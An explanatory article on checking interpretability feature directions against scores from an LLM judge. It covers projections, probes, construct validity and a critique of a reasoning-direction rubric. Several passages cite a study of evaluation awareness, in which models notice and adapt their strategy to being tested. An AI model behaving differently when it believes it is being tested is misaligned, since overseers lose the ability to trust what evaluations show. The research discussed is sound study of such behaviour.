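# Validating interpretability directions against LLM-judged scores

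## Feature directions, projections and judged scores

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. A common finding is that a single direction in the space of a language model's internal states represents some property of the input text, such as whether a statement is true or how much reasoning a question requires. To check such a claim, researchers often measure how far the model's internal state for each text lies along the direction, have a second language model grade the same texts for the property, and report how well the two orderings agree.

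The agreement is a single number between −1 and 1. To interpret it, readers need to know how researchers extract a direction from a model and how reliable another model's grades are.

### Hidden states and the idea of a direction

A modern language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, which is a vector (a list of numbers). Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that Nabi (2026) studied in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, has 28 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers.

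A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update as

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

where *h*ₗ is the token's hidden state after layer *l*, *a*ₗ is the output of the layer's attention module, which draws on earlier tokens, and *m*ₗ is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, which works on one token at a time. The running sum goes by the name of residual stream. Because attention carries information forward, the last token's hidden state can hold something about the whole question. Hong and colleagues read it there, at the point where the model is about to produce the first token of its answer. Other researchers average over the tokens. So "the hidden state of a question" is shorthand for a choice of layer and token that somebody made.

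The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode features of their input as directions in this space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to sliders. For each input, the model moves sliders along thousands of directions at once, and the hidden state is the sum of these movements. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version (all features work this way) from a weak one (some do). The strong version looks false. For example, some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. A straight line could not place every day between its two neighbours, because the days at the ends would each have only one. The weak version is almost impossible to refute. Finding a direction for sentiment is not evidence of a direction for honesty, and a result from one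 model may not hold in another. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only relative to a particular model, a place in that model, a definition of the feature and a dataset.

The definition of a feature can greatly affect how well a linear method detects it. One example is OthelloGPT, a model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear method applied to its hidden states was 62–75% accurate at classifying stones as black or white, but 99% accurate at classifying them as "my stone" or "your stone". A grading rubric also defines a feature, so its wording needs the same scrutiny.

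### Two ways to compute a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Researchers collect some texts that have the property and some that lack it, run the model on all of them, average the hidden states within each group, and subtract:

*r* = (mean of *h*(*x*) over texts with the property) − (mean of *h*(*x*) over texts without it)

Dividing *r* by its own length ‖*r*‖ gives a vector of length 1, written *r̂*. This is the feature direction. Any text, including one from neither group, then gets a score

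*s*(*x*) = *r̂* · *h*(*x*)

where the dot means: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The score is the text's projection onto the direction.

Suppose a model's hidden states had only three numbers. Two reasoning questions have hidden states (4, 3, 1) and (2, 5, 3), and two recall questions have (0, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 0). The group means are (3, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 1), and the difference between them is *r* = (2, 2, 1). Its length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so the unit vector is *r̂* = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). A fifth question with hidden state (3, 2, 2) has a projection of 2/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 2 = 4. The reasoning questions have projections of 5 and 5.67 and the recall questions 2 and 2.67, so the fifth question falls between the groups, slightly nearer the reasoning pair.

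The 4 is meaningful only relative to the other projections. Nabi, for example, subtracts the average hidden state of the training texts before projecting, which shifts every projection by the same amount without changing their order.

The other usual recipe trains a linear probe, a classifier that sees a hidden state and estimates the probability that the text has the property:

*p*(*x*) = σ(*w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

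Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the estimated probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Dividing *w* by its length also gives a direction, and researchers project onto it in the same way.

The two recipes can give different directions, for a reason Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth*. A model may encode truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. If the unrelated feature varies between statements but is equally common among true and false ones, it averages out of the difference in means, which then points along truth. Logistic regression, the standard method for fitting the formula above, tilts the probe away from the truth direction to remove interference from the unrelated feature, which improves classification but makes the probe a less accurate estimate of the truth direction.

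A probe's weights can point in a very different direction from the feature it detects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on hidden states from models' written-out reasoning to predict which states, when transplanted into a run where the model answers at once, would make it answer correctly. Across 150 probes, the difference in means nearly coincided with what they call the activation pattern, the direction along which the hidden states vary together with the probe's output (median cosine 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). The probe's weights had a median cosine with that pattern of only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, an angle of more than 70 degrees. The weights also changed more when the training questions changed.

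These differences may not show up in classification accuracy. Nabi compared both kinds of direction on 400 questions, half reasoning-oriented and half factual recall, and each reached an AUROC of 1.00 at its best layer. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one, and 0.5 is chance level. When a paper reports "the direction for X", its accuracy figures may therefore not reveal which method produced that direction.

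### Grades from a second model

In this literature, a judge is a language model that researchers prompt with a text and a written rubric to get a score. Researchers use judges because most properties of interest have no answer key. For example, an arithmetic problem has a correct answer, but no answer key gives the amount of reasoning it demands. People could grade such properties, but they would be slow. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined how openly models state that they are being tested. It used GPT-5.4 to grade 3,000 responses from each of six models on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test).

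An LLM judge's scores contain measurement error. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in LLM judges, finds that their scores agree better with human annotations on qualities where the annotators also agree more with each other, such as completeness and helpfulness. Even for these qualities, it reports only that the rank correlations are above 0.4.

With a direction and a judge in hand, the validation step is short:

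1. Project. Run the model on each text, take the hidden state at the chosen layer and token, and compute its dot product with the unit direction. Preferably the texts played no part in building the direction.
2. Grade. Give the judge the same texts, or the model's responses to them, and record a score for each. The judge sees only text, never hidden states.
3. Rank. Order the items once by projection and once by judge score, giving tied items their average rank.
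4. Correlate. Compute the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, which is Spearman's ρ.

Published values of ρ vary widely. Hong and colleagues report 0.84 for a reasoning direction in one model, while Heidari and colleagues found no absolute value above 0.19 at any layer of their six models. However, the judge in the first study graded questions, and the judge in the second graded what the models wrote.

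### Four readings of a high correlation

The modest interpretation of a high ρ is that the property is decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state can rank texts by how much of the property they have. A high ρ supports this interpretation well if the texts were not used to find the direction. However, it directly shows only that the judge's score is decodable, and this extends to the property only to the extent that the judge grades it correctly.

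Researchers often want to make the stronger claim that the projection is graded, meaning that it rises step by step with the property and doesn't just jump between two levels. In the toy example, the four original questions form two clumps, around 2.3 and 5.3. A judge who gave both reasoning questions high scores and both recall questions low scores would agree closely with the projection even if the order within each pair were noise. Evidence that the projection is graded has to come from differences within the clumps or from items that fall between them.

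*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that a score can perfectly separate texts with a property from texts without it, yet not be specific to that property. Let *T* be the target property and *N* a nuisance, each either 0 or 1, and compare the scores *s*₁ = *T* and *s*₂ = *T* + 0.5*N* (any multiplier between 0 and 1 would do). Under *s*₂, texts with the property score 1 or 1.5 and texts without it score 0 or 0.5. Every positive still outranks every negative, so both scores have a perfect AUROC of 1. But changing *N* alone changes *s*₂ and leaves *s*₁ the same. The toy direction could have this fault. If its third coordinate tracked question length, padding the fifth question until that coordinate rose from 2 to 5 would raise the question's projection from 4 to 5, equal to that of one of the reasoning questions, even though the question had become no harder to work out.

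Klein also found the fault in real models. He trained probes for whether a restaurant review praises the service, using reviews in which opinions of service and food mostly went together. For one model, he looked at the probes that were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best. Edits that changed only the opinion of the food moved these probes' "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service.

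No correlation can establish the strongest claim, that the model uses the direction when it produces its output, because a hidden state can contain information that later layers don't use. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a direction in Qwen-1.5B carried statistically significant information about capitulation (the model flipping its answer), but ablating the direction (removing it from the hidden states) did not change the model's behaviour at all. In another model, ablating a direction with better probe performance cut flips by 4.8 percentage points.

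Conversely, a direction can influence the judge score even when ρ is low. Heidari and colleagues found almost no correlation between projection and judge score, yet steering (adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model runs) raised the average judge score by between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced much the same problem decades earlier with tests of intelligence and personality. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses cases where no available criterion fully defines the quality a test is meant to measure. In one example, dot-counting on a drawing test supposedly indicates "compulsive rigidity". The natural check is to compare the test with psychiatrists' ratings, which play the same role as a language-model judge's scores. But a psychiatrist may have called a patient rigid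 because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and dot-counting could be just as good a sign as that. If the test and the ratings agree, Cronbach and Meehl would conclude that both assess some common factor. They would not treat the ratings as the standard until someone had shown that they were excellent measures. If the two disagree, the correlation alone cannot show whether the fault lies in the test, the ratings or the idea of rigidity itself.

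Their remedy was to collect many correlations, including some that ought to be low. They imagine a test that correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness. These correlations fit a test of anxiety, but a sceptic might say the test measures academic ambition. Negligible correlations with social class and vocational aim would make that explanation much less plausible.

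Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this into a procedure. Convergent validity is agreement with independent measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity is weak agreement with measures of different things. They asked researchers to measure several traits by several methods each and to tabulate all the correlations, because measures that use the same method can correlate even when they measure different traits. In one set of data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and of honesty correlated at 0.74, while the courtesy ratings correlated at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates seem to have formed a general opinion of each child and used it to rate every trait.

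In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the property a feature direction is meant to represent is the trait, and the projection and the judge are two methods of measuring it. If the trait is reasoning demand, the projection should correlate with the judge's grades for reasoning demand, and more strongly than with the same judge's grades for another trait, such as obscurity of subject matter. It should also correlate more strongly with the reasoning grades than with projections onto a direction built for obscurity. Passing these tests would support the claim that the direction is specific, at least relative to obscurity. It would not show whether the model uses the direction, because the correlations are computed without changing any hidden states.

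Campbell and Fiske complained that most published evidence consisted of fragments, and that one of the two most common kinds was a single trait measured by two methods. A single correlation (ρ) between projections and judge scores is a fragment of this kind. It is evidence of convergence only to the extent that the two methods are independent, which Campbell and Fiske regarded as a matter of degree. A direction built from texts the judge sorted is less independent of the judge's scores than one built from labels from another source.

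## The reasoning-direction study and its projections

Language models sometimes solve a problem but fail on a slightly altered version. Hong and colleagues, who reported the correlation of 0.84, attribute these failures to memorisation, in which the model recalls something close to the original problem instead of working out the new one. They hypothesised that a single direction in the hidden states controls the balance between reasoning and recall, which they named a Linear Reasoning Feature (LiReF).

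To find the direction, Hong and colleagues needed questions labelled by whether they call for reasoning or recall. These labels may not match what the model does with a question, which is what the hypothesis is about. A model may answer a maths problem from memory if the problem was in its training data, and Hong and colleagues suspect this happens with GSM8K, one of their own reasoning benchmarks.

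### From graded questions to a direction

The study covers eight fairly small open models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo2-7B. Base versions have learned only to continue text, and instruction-tuned versions have had further training in following requests.

The grading covers only one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including mathematics, law and psychology. Some questions need calculation and others need only recall. Hong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o use a written rubric to grade every question from 0 (recall) to 1 (multi-step reasoning). Questions with a score above 0.5 went into the reasoning group, and those at 0.5 or below went into the memory group.

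The study assigned each of four other benchmarks to a single group, without grades. The reasoning group included GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and MGSM, which has such problems in ten other languages. The memory group included PopQA, which asks for single facts about people and things, and the humanities part of C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions.

At every layer, Hong and colleagues compute the direction as the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states at the last token of the prompt. Each question counts equally, so a benchmark that contributes more questions has more influence on its group's mean.

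Hong and colleagues then plotted the hidden states from a middle layer of each base model in two dimensions, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The two groups formed separate clouds in all four models. The same direction separated them in English and Chinese, in multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and in subjects as different as physics and history. They take this as evidence that the direction reflects more than superficial wording.

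In all eight models, reasoning questions mostly had a positive cosine similarity with the direction and memory questions mostly a negative one, especially in the middle layers. In every family except OLMo2, the base and instruction-tuned versions had very similar profiles across layers. Based on this similarity, the study suggests that the feature may arise during pretraining, before instruction tuning. Nabi, who studied a different model, does not dispute that one direction can separate the two kinds of question.

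### Two correlations and the claim of a spectrum

To see what happens between the separate groups, Hong and colleagues compared the projections of MMLU-Pro questions with GPT-4o's scores. Spearman's ρ was 0.840 for LLaMA3-8B-base and 0.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3-base. They conclude that reasoning and memory form a spectrum, in which the projection rises gradually with the score and questions with projections near zero probably need both abilities.

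Hong and colleagues drew a supporting observation from coding, which earlier studies had described as needing both recall and reasoning. They added two sets of short programming tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, to the plots for the same two models, and both sets lay near the boundary between the groups.

This is weaker support than it may seem. The boundary is a line that logistic regression fitted in a two-dimensional plot, and it need not coincide with a projection of zero. More importantly, a text can lie between two groups without being a mixture of them. Programming tasks look quite unlike exam questions, so they could land in the middle because they have little to do with either group. Plotting unrelated texts, such as recipes, would have helped to test this. If recipes also landed near the boundary, a position there would not show that a task combines reasoning and recall.

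Hong and colleagues published a later version in July 2025, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The later version uses the same method and reports the same two correlations. It still doesn't give ρ for the other six models or state in the main text which layer the projections come from. It adds a comparison of GPT-4o's scores with human ratings and a link to the code and data.

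The study's chart of the correlation has twelve score levels: 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. No question in the chart has a score of 0.5, although the spectrum claim is largely about questions that need both abilities.

The other detail is the *p*-values, which make it possible to estimate how many questions the chart covers. The text describes it as covering each question in MMLU-Pro. The usual significance test for ρ computes

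*t* = ρ√((*n* − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

where *n* is the number of questions, and converts *t* into a *p*-value. For LLaMA, ρ = 0.840 and *p* = 5.31 × 10⁻¹⁶¹, which requires *n* to be about 600. Mistral's values (0.752 and 2.07 × 10⁻¹¹⁰) also give about 600. With all 12,000 questions, LLaMA's *p*-value would have been below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

Sampling 50 questions from each of the twelve levels would give exactly 600, though the main text does not describe such a sample. If the questions were chosen this way, rare scores count as much as common ones, and ρ over the whole benchmark could be higher or lower than 0.84.

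### Choosing a layer and a token

The unreported layer matters because the order of questions by projection can change from one layer to the next. Suppose question A has a projection of 2 at one layer and question B has a projection of 3. If the next layer adds 2.5 along the direction for A but only 0.5 for B, A's projection becomes 4.5 and B's becomes 3.5, so their order reverses. Researchers also recompute the direction at every layer, which can change the order further. Without knowing the layer, readers can't tell whether 0.84 is typical of the middle layers or the highest value among them, and picking the layer with the highest value introduces bias.

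The choice of token can matter just as much. Heidari and colleagues built their evaluation-awareness direction from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair gave the same task, but one presented it as ordinary use and the other as a test. They subtracted the test version from the ordinary one, so a higher projection means a prompt looks more like ordinary use. They then checked whether the direction could separate real user requests from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

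In Nemotron3-49B, one of the six models Heidari and colleagues studied, the last-token projection separated the two sets well in the earliest layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8, but was close to chance in all later layers. When they averaged the projection over all the tokens of each prompt, the middle and late layers also separated the sets, but with an AUROC of about 0.3. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the projection ranks most pairs of prompts, one from each set, in the wrong order.

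So averaging did recover a difference in the middle layers, but with its sign reversed. A cut-off that Heidari and colleagues had set using two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, therefore misclassified most MASK prompts. They conclude that the separation is real but that its sign depends on the benchmark. Reporting only the strength of the separation, or only the absolute value of a correlation, would hide the sign.

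Averaging also makes the result depend on prompt length. If one token has a projection of 50 and every other token has a projection of 0, the average is 2.5 in a prompt of 20 tokens but 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens. Projecting the average hidden state gives the same number, because the projection is a weighted sum. The last-token projection avoids this dilution, but it misses any information that the model has not carried forward to the last token.

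Changing the token does not help if the projections and the scores are unrelated. Heidari and colleagues compared four choices of token or average in four models, using a second set of judge scores from 0 to 100. The largest absolute ρ at any layer was 0.169 for the last prompt token, 0.080 for the prompt average, 0.135 for the last response token, and 0.163 for the response average. Random directions did about as well, so the differences between these four values are weak evidence of which choice is best.

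### A direction built in one place and read in another

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used different tokens to build a direction and to read it. Their tool predicts a chatbot's personality from its system prompt, the instructions the chatbot receives before a conversation begins. The tool is based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and covers eight traits, including empathy, formality and toxicity.

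For each trait, Karny and colleagues had the model answer 40 questions under ten system prompts, five that asked for the trait and five that asked for its opposite. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how strongly each of the 400 responses showed the trait on a 100-point scale. They kept responses to the trait prompts that scored above 50 and responses to the opposite prompts that scored below 50. They then averaged the hidden states over all tokens of each response and took the difference between the means of the two groups.

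To score a new system prompt, however, they projected the hidden state of the prompt's last token, before the chatbot had written anything. A direction that works for averages over responses may not work for this single hidden state, so this step needed a separate test.

Karny and colleagues compared the projections with intended trait levels, without using a judge. They asked Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model, to write five system prompts meant to express a trait at each level from 1 to 5, for a total of 25 prompts per trait. They fitted a straight line between the intended level and the projection and reported R², the share of the variation in projections that the line accounts for. In a regression with one predictor, the square root of R² is the size of the ordinary correlation, which makes the results easier to compare with other studies.

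| Trait | R² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 | about 0.75 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 | 0.58 |

Unlike judge scores, intended levels can't be misgraded, because the researchers set them in advance. But a prompt Haiku wrote for empathy level 3 may not express empathy at that level. The samples are also small. With 25 prompts, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.80. Karny and colleagues also chose the layer (20 of 26) by its average R² on these same prompts, which probably inflates the figures somewhat.

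Karny and colleagues noticed two effects unrelated to personality. Shorter prompts had projections further from zero than longer prompts with equivalent content, and projections were stable only when prompts consisted of complete, properly punctuated sentences. They suggest that the length effect comes from averaging over more tokens, which would add noise. This explanation does not fit their formula, which uses only the last token of the system prompt.

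If one prompt ends in a full stop and another ends in a word, their last hidden states differ partly because their last tokens differ. Heidari and colleagues reduce this punctuation effect by reading the hidden state at the last token after adding the model's chat template, the fixed formatting that surrounds a user's message, so that different prompts normally end in the same token.

### Centring and vector length

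After choosing a layer and a token, researchers still have to decide how to turn the hidden state into a number. They can use the projection as it stands. They can also centre the hidden states first, which means subtracting an average hidden state from each one. Or they can compute cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the length of the hidden state:

cos(*x*) = *r̂* · *h*(*x*) / ‖*h*(*x*)‖

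With the toy direction from earlier, *r̂* = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), these choices affect the order of two new questions. Question P has the hidden state (2, 2, 1), with length 3, and question Q has (6, 0, 0), with length 6. The average hidden state of the four original toy questions is (2, 3, 1.5).

| Measure | P | Q | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 3 | 4 | Q |
| Projection after centring | −0.83 | 0.17 | Q |
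| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.67 | P |
| Cosine similarity after centring | −0.75 | 0.03 | Q |

Subtracting the same average hidden state, *m*, from every question's hidden state, *h*, cannot change the order of the projections. Centring this way gives *r̂* · (*h* − *m*) = *r̂* · *h* − *r̂* · *m*, and the last term is the same for every question. Here every projection falls by 3.83, and ρ stays the same. Subtracting a separate average for each benchmark, however, could change the order of questions from different benchmarks.

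Cosine similarity can reverse the order because it divides each question's projection by the length of that question's vector. P points exactly along the direction, but Q is so much longer that it has the larger projection even though it points mostly elsewhere. Centring changes each vector's length and its angle to the direction, so it can reverse the order of the cosines again, as the last row of the table shows.

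Neither projection nor cosine similarity is always the right measure. The projection measures how far a hidden state extends along the direction, while cosine similarity measures how closely it points that way. One argument for cosine similarity is that most current language models rescale a hidden state before each module processes it, so its overall length has less effect on later computation. However, difference in means averages hidden states at their original lengths, so the plain projection matches how researchers built the direction.

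Hong and colleagues use cosine similarity for their comparison across layers, which covers all eight models, and the plain projection for the correlations with GPT-4o's scores, which cover two. The cosine results show that the groups tend to fall on opposite sides of zero, but not how well the projection would order individual questions, so they can't replace the missing correlations for the other six models.

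Centring matters much more when researchers interpret the zero point. In the original toy example, the reasoning questions had projections of 5 and 5.67 and the recall questions had 2 and 2.67, so all four were positive. After centring, the reasoning projections become 1.17 and 1.83, and the recall projections become −1.83 and −1.17. The difference-in-means formula ensures that the gap between the two group averages always equals the length of *r* (3 in this example), but does not determine where zero falls.

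The claim that questions near zero need both reasoning and recall therefore depends on zero lying between the groups. Hong and colleagues' projection formula has no centring term, so it does not guarantee this by itself. Centring on the average of all questions would put zero between the two group averages, but not necessarily halfway. If there were three times as many reasoning questions as memory questions, zero would lie three quarters of the way from the memory average to the reasoning average.

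Hong and colleagues also rely on the sign of the projection to find questions that a model seems to treat in the wrong way. One question is about how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times as high. They class it as a memory question, but its hidden state in LLaMA3-8B-base lay on the reasoning side, and the model wrongly calculated a new speed instead of recalling that frequency makes no difference. The example fits their account well, but moving the projection's zero point would change which questions count as mismatches without changing the questions' ranks or the ρ of 0.84.

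## What the judge is asked to score

Hong and colleagues classed the sound-wave question as a memory question because of the score GPT-4o gave it. So for MMLU-Pro, "reasoning" means whatever gets a high score under GPT-4o's written instructions.

### The instructions to GPT-4o

GPT-4o receives a question and its answer options, and nothing else. It has to write a justification of one or two sentences and give a score. Hong and colleagues give calculations, formulas and deductions as examples of the multi-step reasoning that scores 1, and they place not only factual recall but also "the inference of humanities knowledge" at 0. They then add point rules:

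- add 0.5 if the question contains numerical values or percentages
- add 0.3 for each calculation step it requires
- add 0.2 if it requires unit conversions
- subtract 0.4 if the answer appears verbatim in STEM textbooks
- keep the total between 0 and 1.

The sound-wave question mentions a frequency of 4*f*, so it gains 0.5 for the number. If textbooks state the answer word for word, the question loses 0.4 and ends at 0.1.

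The prompt ends with three worked examples. A textbook question about polarisation scores 0, and a question that asks for 3, 3⅛, 3.8 and 3.18 in descending order scores 0.95. A legal problem about whether the owner of an apartment building must compensate an injured neighbour scores 0.35. The accompanying analysis describes this problem as "requiring multi-step reasoning" but explains the score by saying that it is a humanities question and leans towards memorisation.

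A legal deduction fits both ends of this scale, because deduction points to 1 and inference from humanities knowledge points to 0. The example's score favours memory, and since the study's cut-off is 0.5, a question with the same score goes in the memory group.

### Four questions scored by hand

The effect of the point rules is easiest to see on invented questions. Assume that the answer options contain no digits.

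1. A box holds 12 pencils. Maria buys 3 boxes and gives away 7 pencils. How many does she have left?
2. Which treaty of 1919 formally ended the war between Germany and the Allied Powers?
3. A lease forbids subletting without the landlord's written consent. The landlord agrees by phone, the tenant sublets, and the landlord then accepts rent from the subtenant. By statute, a landlord who knows of a breach and afterwards accepts rent has waived it. Can the landlord evict the tenant for subletting?
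4. A box holds twelve pencils. Maria buys three boxes and gives away seven pencils. How many does she have left?

| Question | Numerical values | Calculation steps | Total | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencils, in digits | 0.5 | 2 × 0.3 | 1.1, capped at 1 | Reasoning |
| Treaty | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Memory |
| Lease | 0 | 0 | 0 | Memory |
| Pencils, in words | 0 | 2 × 0.3 | 0.6 | Reasoning |

The lease question requires the most reasoning. The phone call did not count as written consent, so the tenant was in breach. But the landlord knew about the subletting and took the rent anyway, which waived the breach, so the answer is no. The rules award no points for this reasoning because none of the steps is a calculation. The treaty question only requires recalling one fact, but it gets 0.5 instead of 0 because of its date.

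Spelling out the numbers lowers the pencil question's score by 0.4 points, although the arithmetic is the same. (The rule is unclear on whether "twelve" counts as a numerical value. If a grader counts it, both versions score 1.) The change would matter more in a question with only one calculation step. "Maria has 12 pencils and gives away 7" scores 0.8 in digits and 0.3 in words, so the spelling alone would move it from the reasoning group to the memory group.

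The textbook rule can also give oddly different scores to two questions that both test recall of a name. A question asking which element Marie and Pierre Curie named after Poland in 1898 scores 0.1 if a chemistry textbook contains the answer verbatim. The treaty question still scores 0.5, because a history textbook is not a STEM textbook.

These totals follow from the written rules, and GPT-4o's actual scores may differ. Every rule is worth a multiple of 0.1, so no combination can produce 0.35, 0.85 or 0.95, yet all three appear in the study's chart. GPT-4o evidently used some discretion, perhaps copying the scores of the worked examples. Under the rules, a dated humanities fact should score 0.5, the score missing from the chart. Either GPT-4o overrode the rule for such questions or the chart omits them. Rewriting a few hundred MMLU-Pro questions with their numbers in words, and grading both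 versions, would show how much the digits contribute to the score.

### How far calculation stands in for reasoning

The rubric has considerable merit. Much of MMLU-Pro is mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering. When a question in these fields gives quantities, it usually asks for another quantity, and people can rarely recall the answer for those particular values.

Behavioural evidence also supports the link. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared models that answered directly with models that first wrote out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, as much as 95% of the total accuracy gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. Most of the gain on MMLU-Pro also came from such items. If needing written steps is a sign that a question demands reasoning, then most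 questions that demand reasoning involve calculation.

However, Sprague and colleagues' result supports the 0.3 points per calculation step better than it supports the 0.5 points for containing a number. An equals sign in a response comes from the model's own working, while a digit in a question may be part of a date.

Explicit rules also make scores repeatable. A second grader can check a 0.8 by looking for one numerical value and one calculation step. Without rules, graders would decide for themselves what counts as reasoning. But repeatable scores can still be consistently biased, and human graders who followed these rules would show the same preference for numbers.

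The score seems to measure how much calculation a question requires reasonably well, but not reasoning in law, history or philosophy. The study's other benchmarks do little to correct this, because the two in the reasoning group are also arithmetic. The name "calculation direction" would fit the reported correlations about as well as "reasoning direction".

### Separate scales for separate demands

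A judge can score each demand of a question separately instead of placing the question on a single scale from memory to reasoning. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) introduces 18 rubrics, each for a different demand. Levels run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example questions for each level. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing a collection called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels").

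ADeLe has separate scales for logical and quantitative reasoning. The logical scale covers applying rules to premises to derive conclusions, which describes the lease question well. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a syllogism about categories named A to E, which they suggest might reach level 4 for logical reasoning. It would score 0 under the point rules of the reasoning-direction study because it has no numbers or calculations.

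Three further ADeLe scales, or groups of scales, separate things that the 0-to-1 score mixes together:

- Knowledge has five scales of its own. A hard diagnosis can therefore score high on both medical knowledge and logic. On a single line, more recall has to mean less reasoning.
- Atypicality measures how unlikely a question is to have appeared in books, tests or on the internet. The 0.4 deduction for textbook answers brings something similar into the reasoning score.
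- Volume rises with the time a competent person would need. Zhou and colleagues point out that ten simple additions in one exercise are harder to get all right than one, but demand no more quantitative reasoning. At 0.3 per step, the ten additions would reach the maximum.

Separate scales can still overlap. Across the ADeLe questions, the scale for learning and abstraction correlated strongly with the scales for logical reasoning and metacognition. The scales also depend on a judge. Five people rated a sample of questions and agreed on consensus levels. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, which the paper calls a Spearman correlation in one place and an index of inter-rater agreement in another. Zhou and colleagues say that the levels have no ground truth and that people are not a gold standard, so they also test whether the levels predict which questions a model will get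 right. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, predictors built on the demand levels did better than those built on text embeddings or fine-tuned language models.

ADeLe includes questions from MMLU-Pro, so the kind of discriminant test Campbell and Fiske called for would need few new materials. Researchers could project those questions onto the reasoning direction and compute ρ separately for the logical and quantitative scales. A general reasoning direction should correlate with both scales, even among questions without quantities, while a calculation direction should correlate mainly with the quantitative scale.

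### The question, the answer and the model's behaviour

GPT-4o scores the text of the question, so the score is the same for every model. If LLaMA had memorised a problem that Mistral had to work out, even a perfect rubric for questions would not capture the difference.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes ADeLe's demands as what "a fully competent solver must satisfy" to answer correctly. This is a sensible definition of reasoning demand, but an 8-billion-parameter model is not a fully competent solver and may do something else. Memorisation in Hong and colleagues' sense depends on the particular model, so a score that is the same for every model can't measure it.

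Grading the model's answer, as Heidari and colleagues' judge did, gets closer to how the model reached it than grading the question does. A judge who read LLaMA's response to the sound-wave question would find an attempted calculation, even though the question counts as recall. But a response shows only what the model wrote. A model can write out steps towards an answer it has memorised, or give a bare answer after computing it in its hidden states.

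Behavioural measures compare how often a model is right under different conditions, and their results can conflict with what a probe appears to find. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) re-examines claims that a probe can tell early on whether an attempt at a problem will succeed. It uses 128 maths problems, with 256 attempts at each by one reasoning model. The share of a problem's other attempts that succeeded predicted the outcome of a given attempt with an AUROC of 0.873, without any information from the attempt itself. Comparisons between attempts at the same problem showed that the probe's apparent success had come mostly from differences between problems, and that it detected very little about how a particular attempt would go.

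### What behavioural measures would add

One measure is the accuracy that a model gains from step-by-step reasoning:

gain(*q*) = P(correct on *q* with written steps) − P(correct on *q* when answering directly)

Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 such comparisons from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points for symbolic tasks, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without. In their own tests of 14 models, they found little or no gain on reading questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, although these questions involve reasoning. They argue that writing helps mainly with carrying out steps and keeping track of the results.

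So this measure also leans towards calculation, though less rigidly than the rubric. One of the larger gains outside mathematics and logic came on a legal-argument task, which Sprague and colleagues say needs substantial reasoning. A low gain is ambiguous, because it can mean that the model recalls the answer, works it out without writing, or fails with or without written steps. Sprague and colleagues tested models from 2024, and a newer model that needs fewer written steps would show smaller gains on the same questions.

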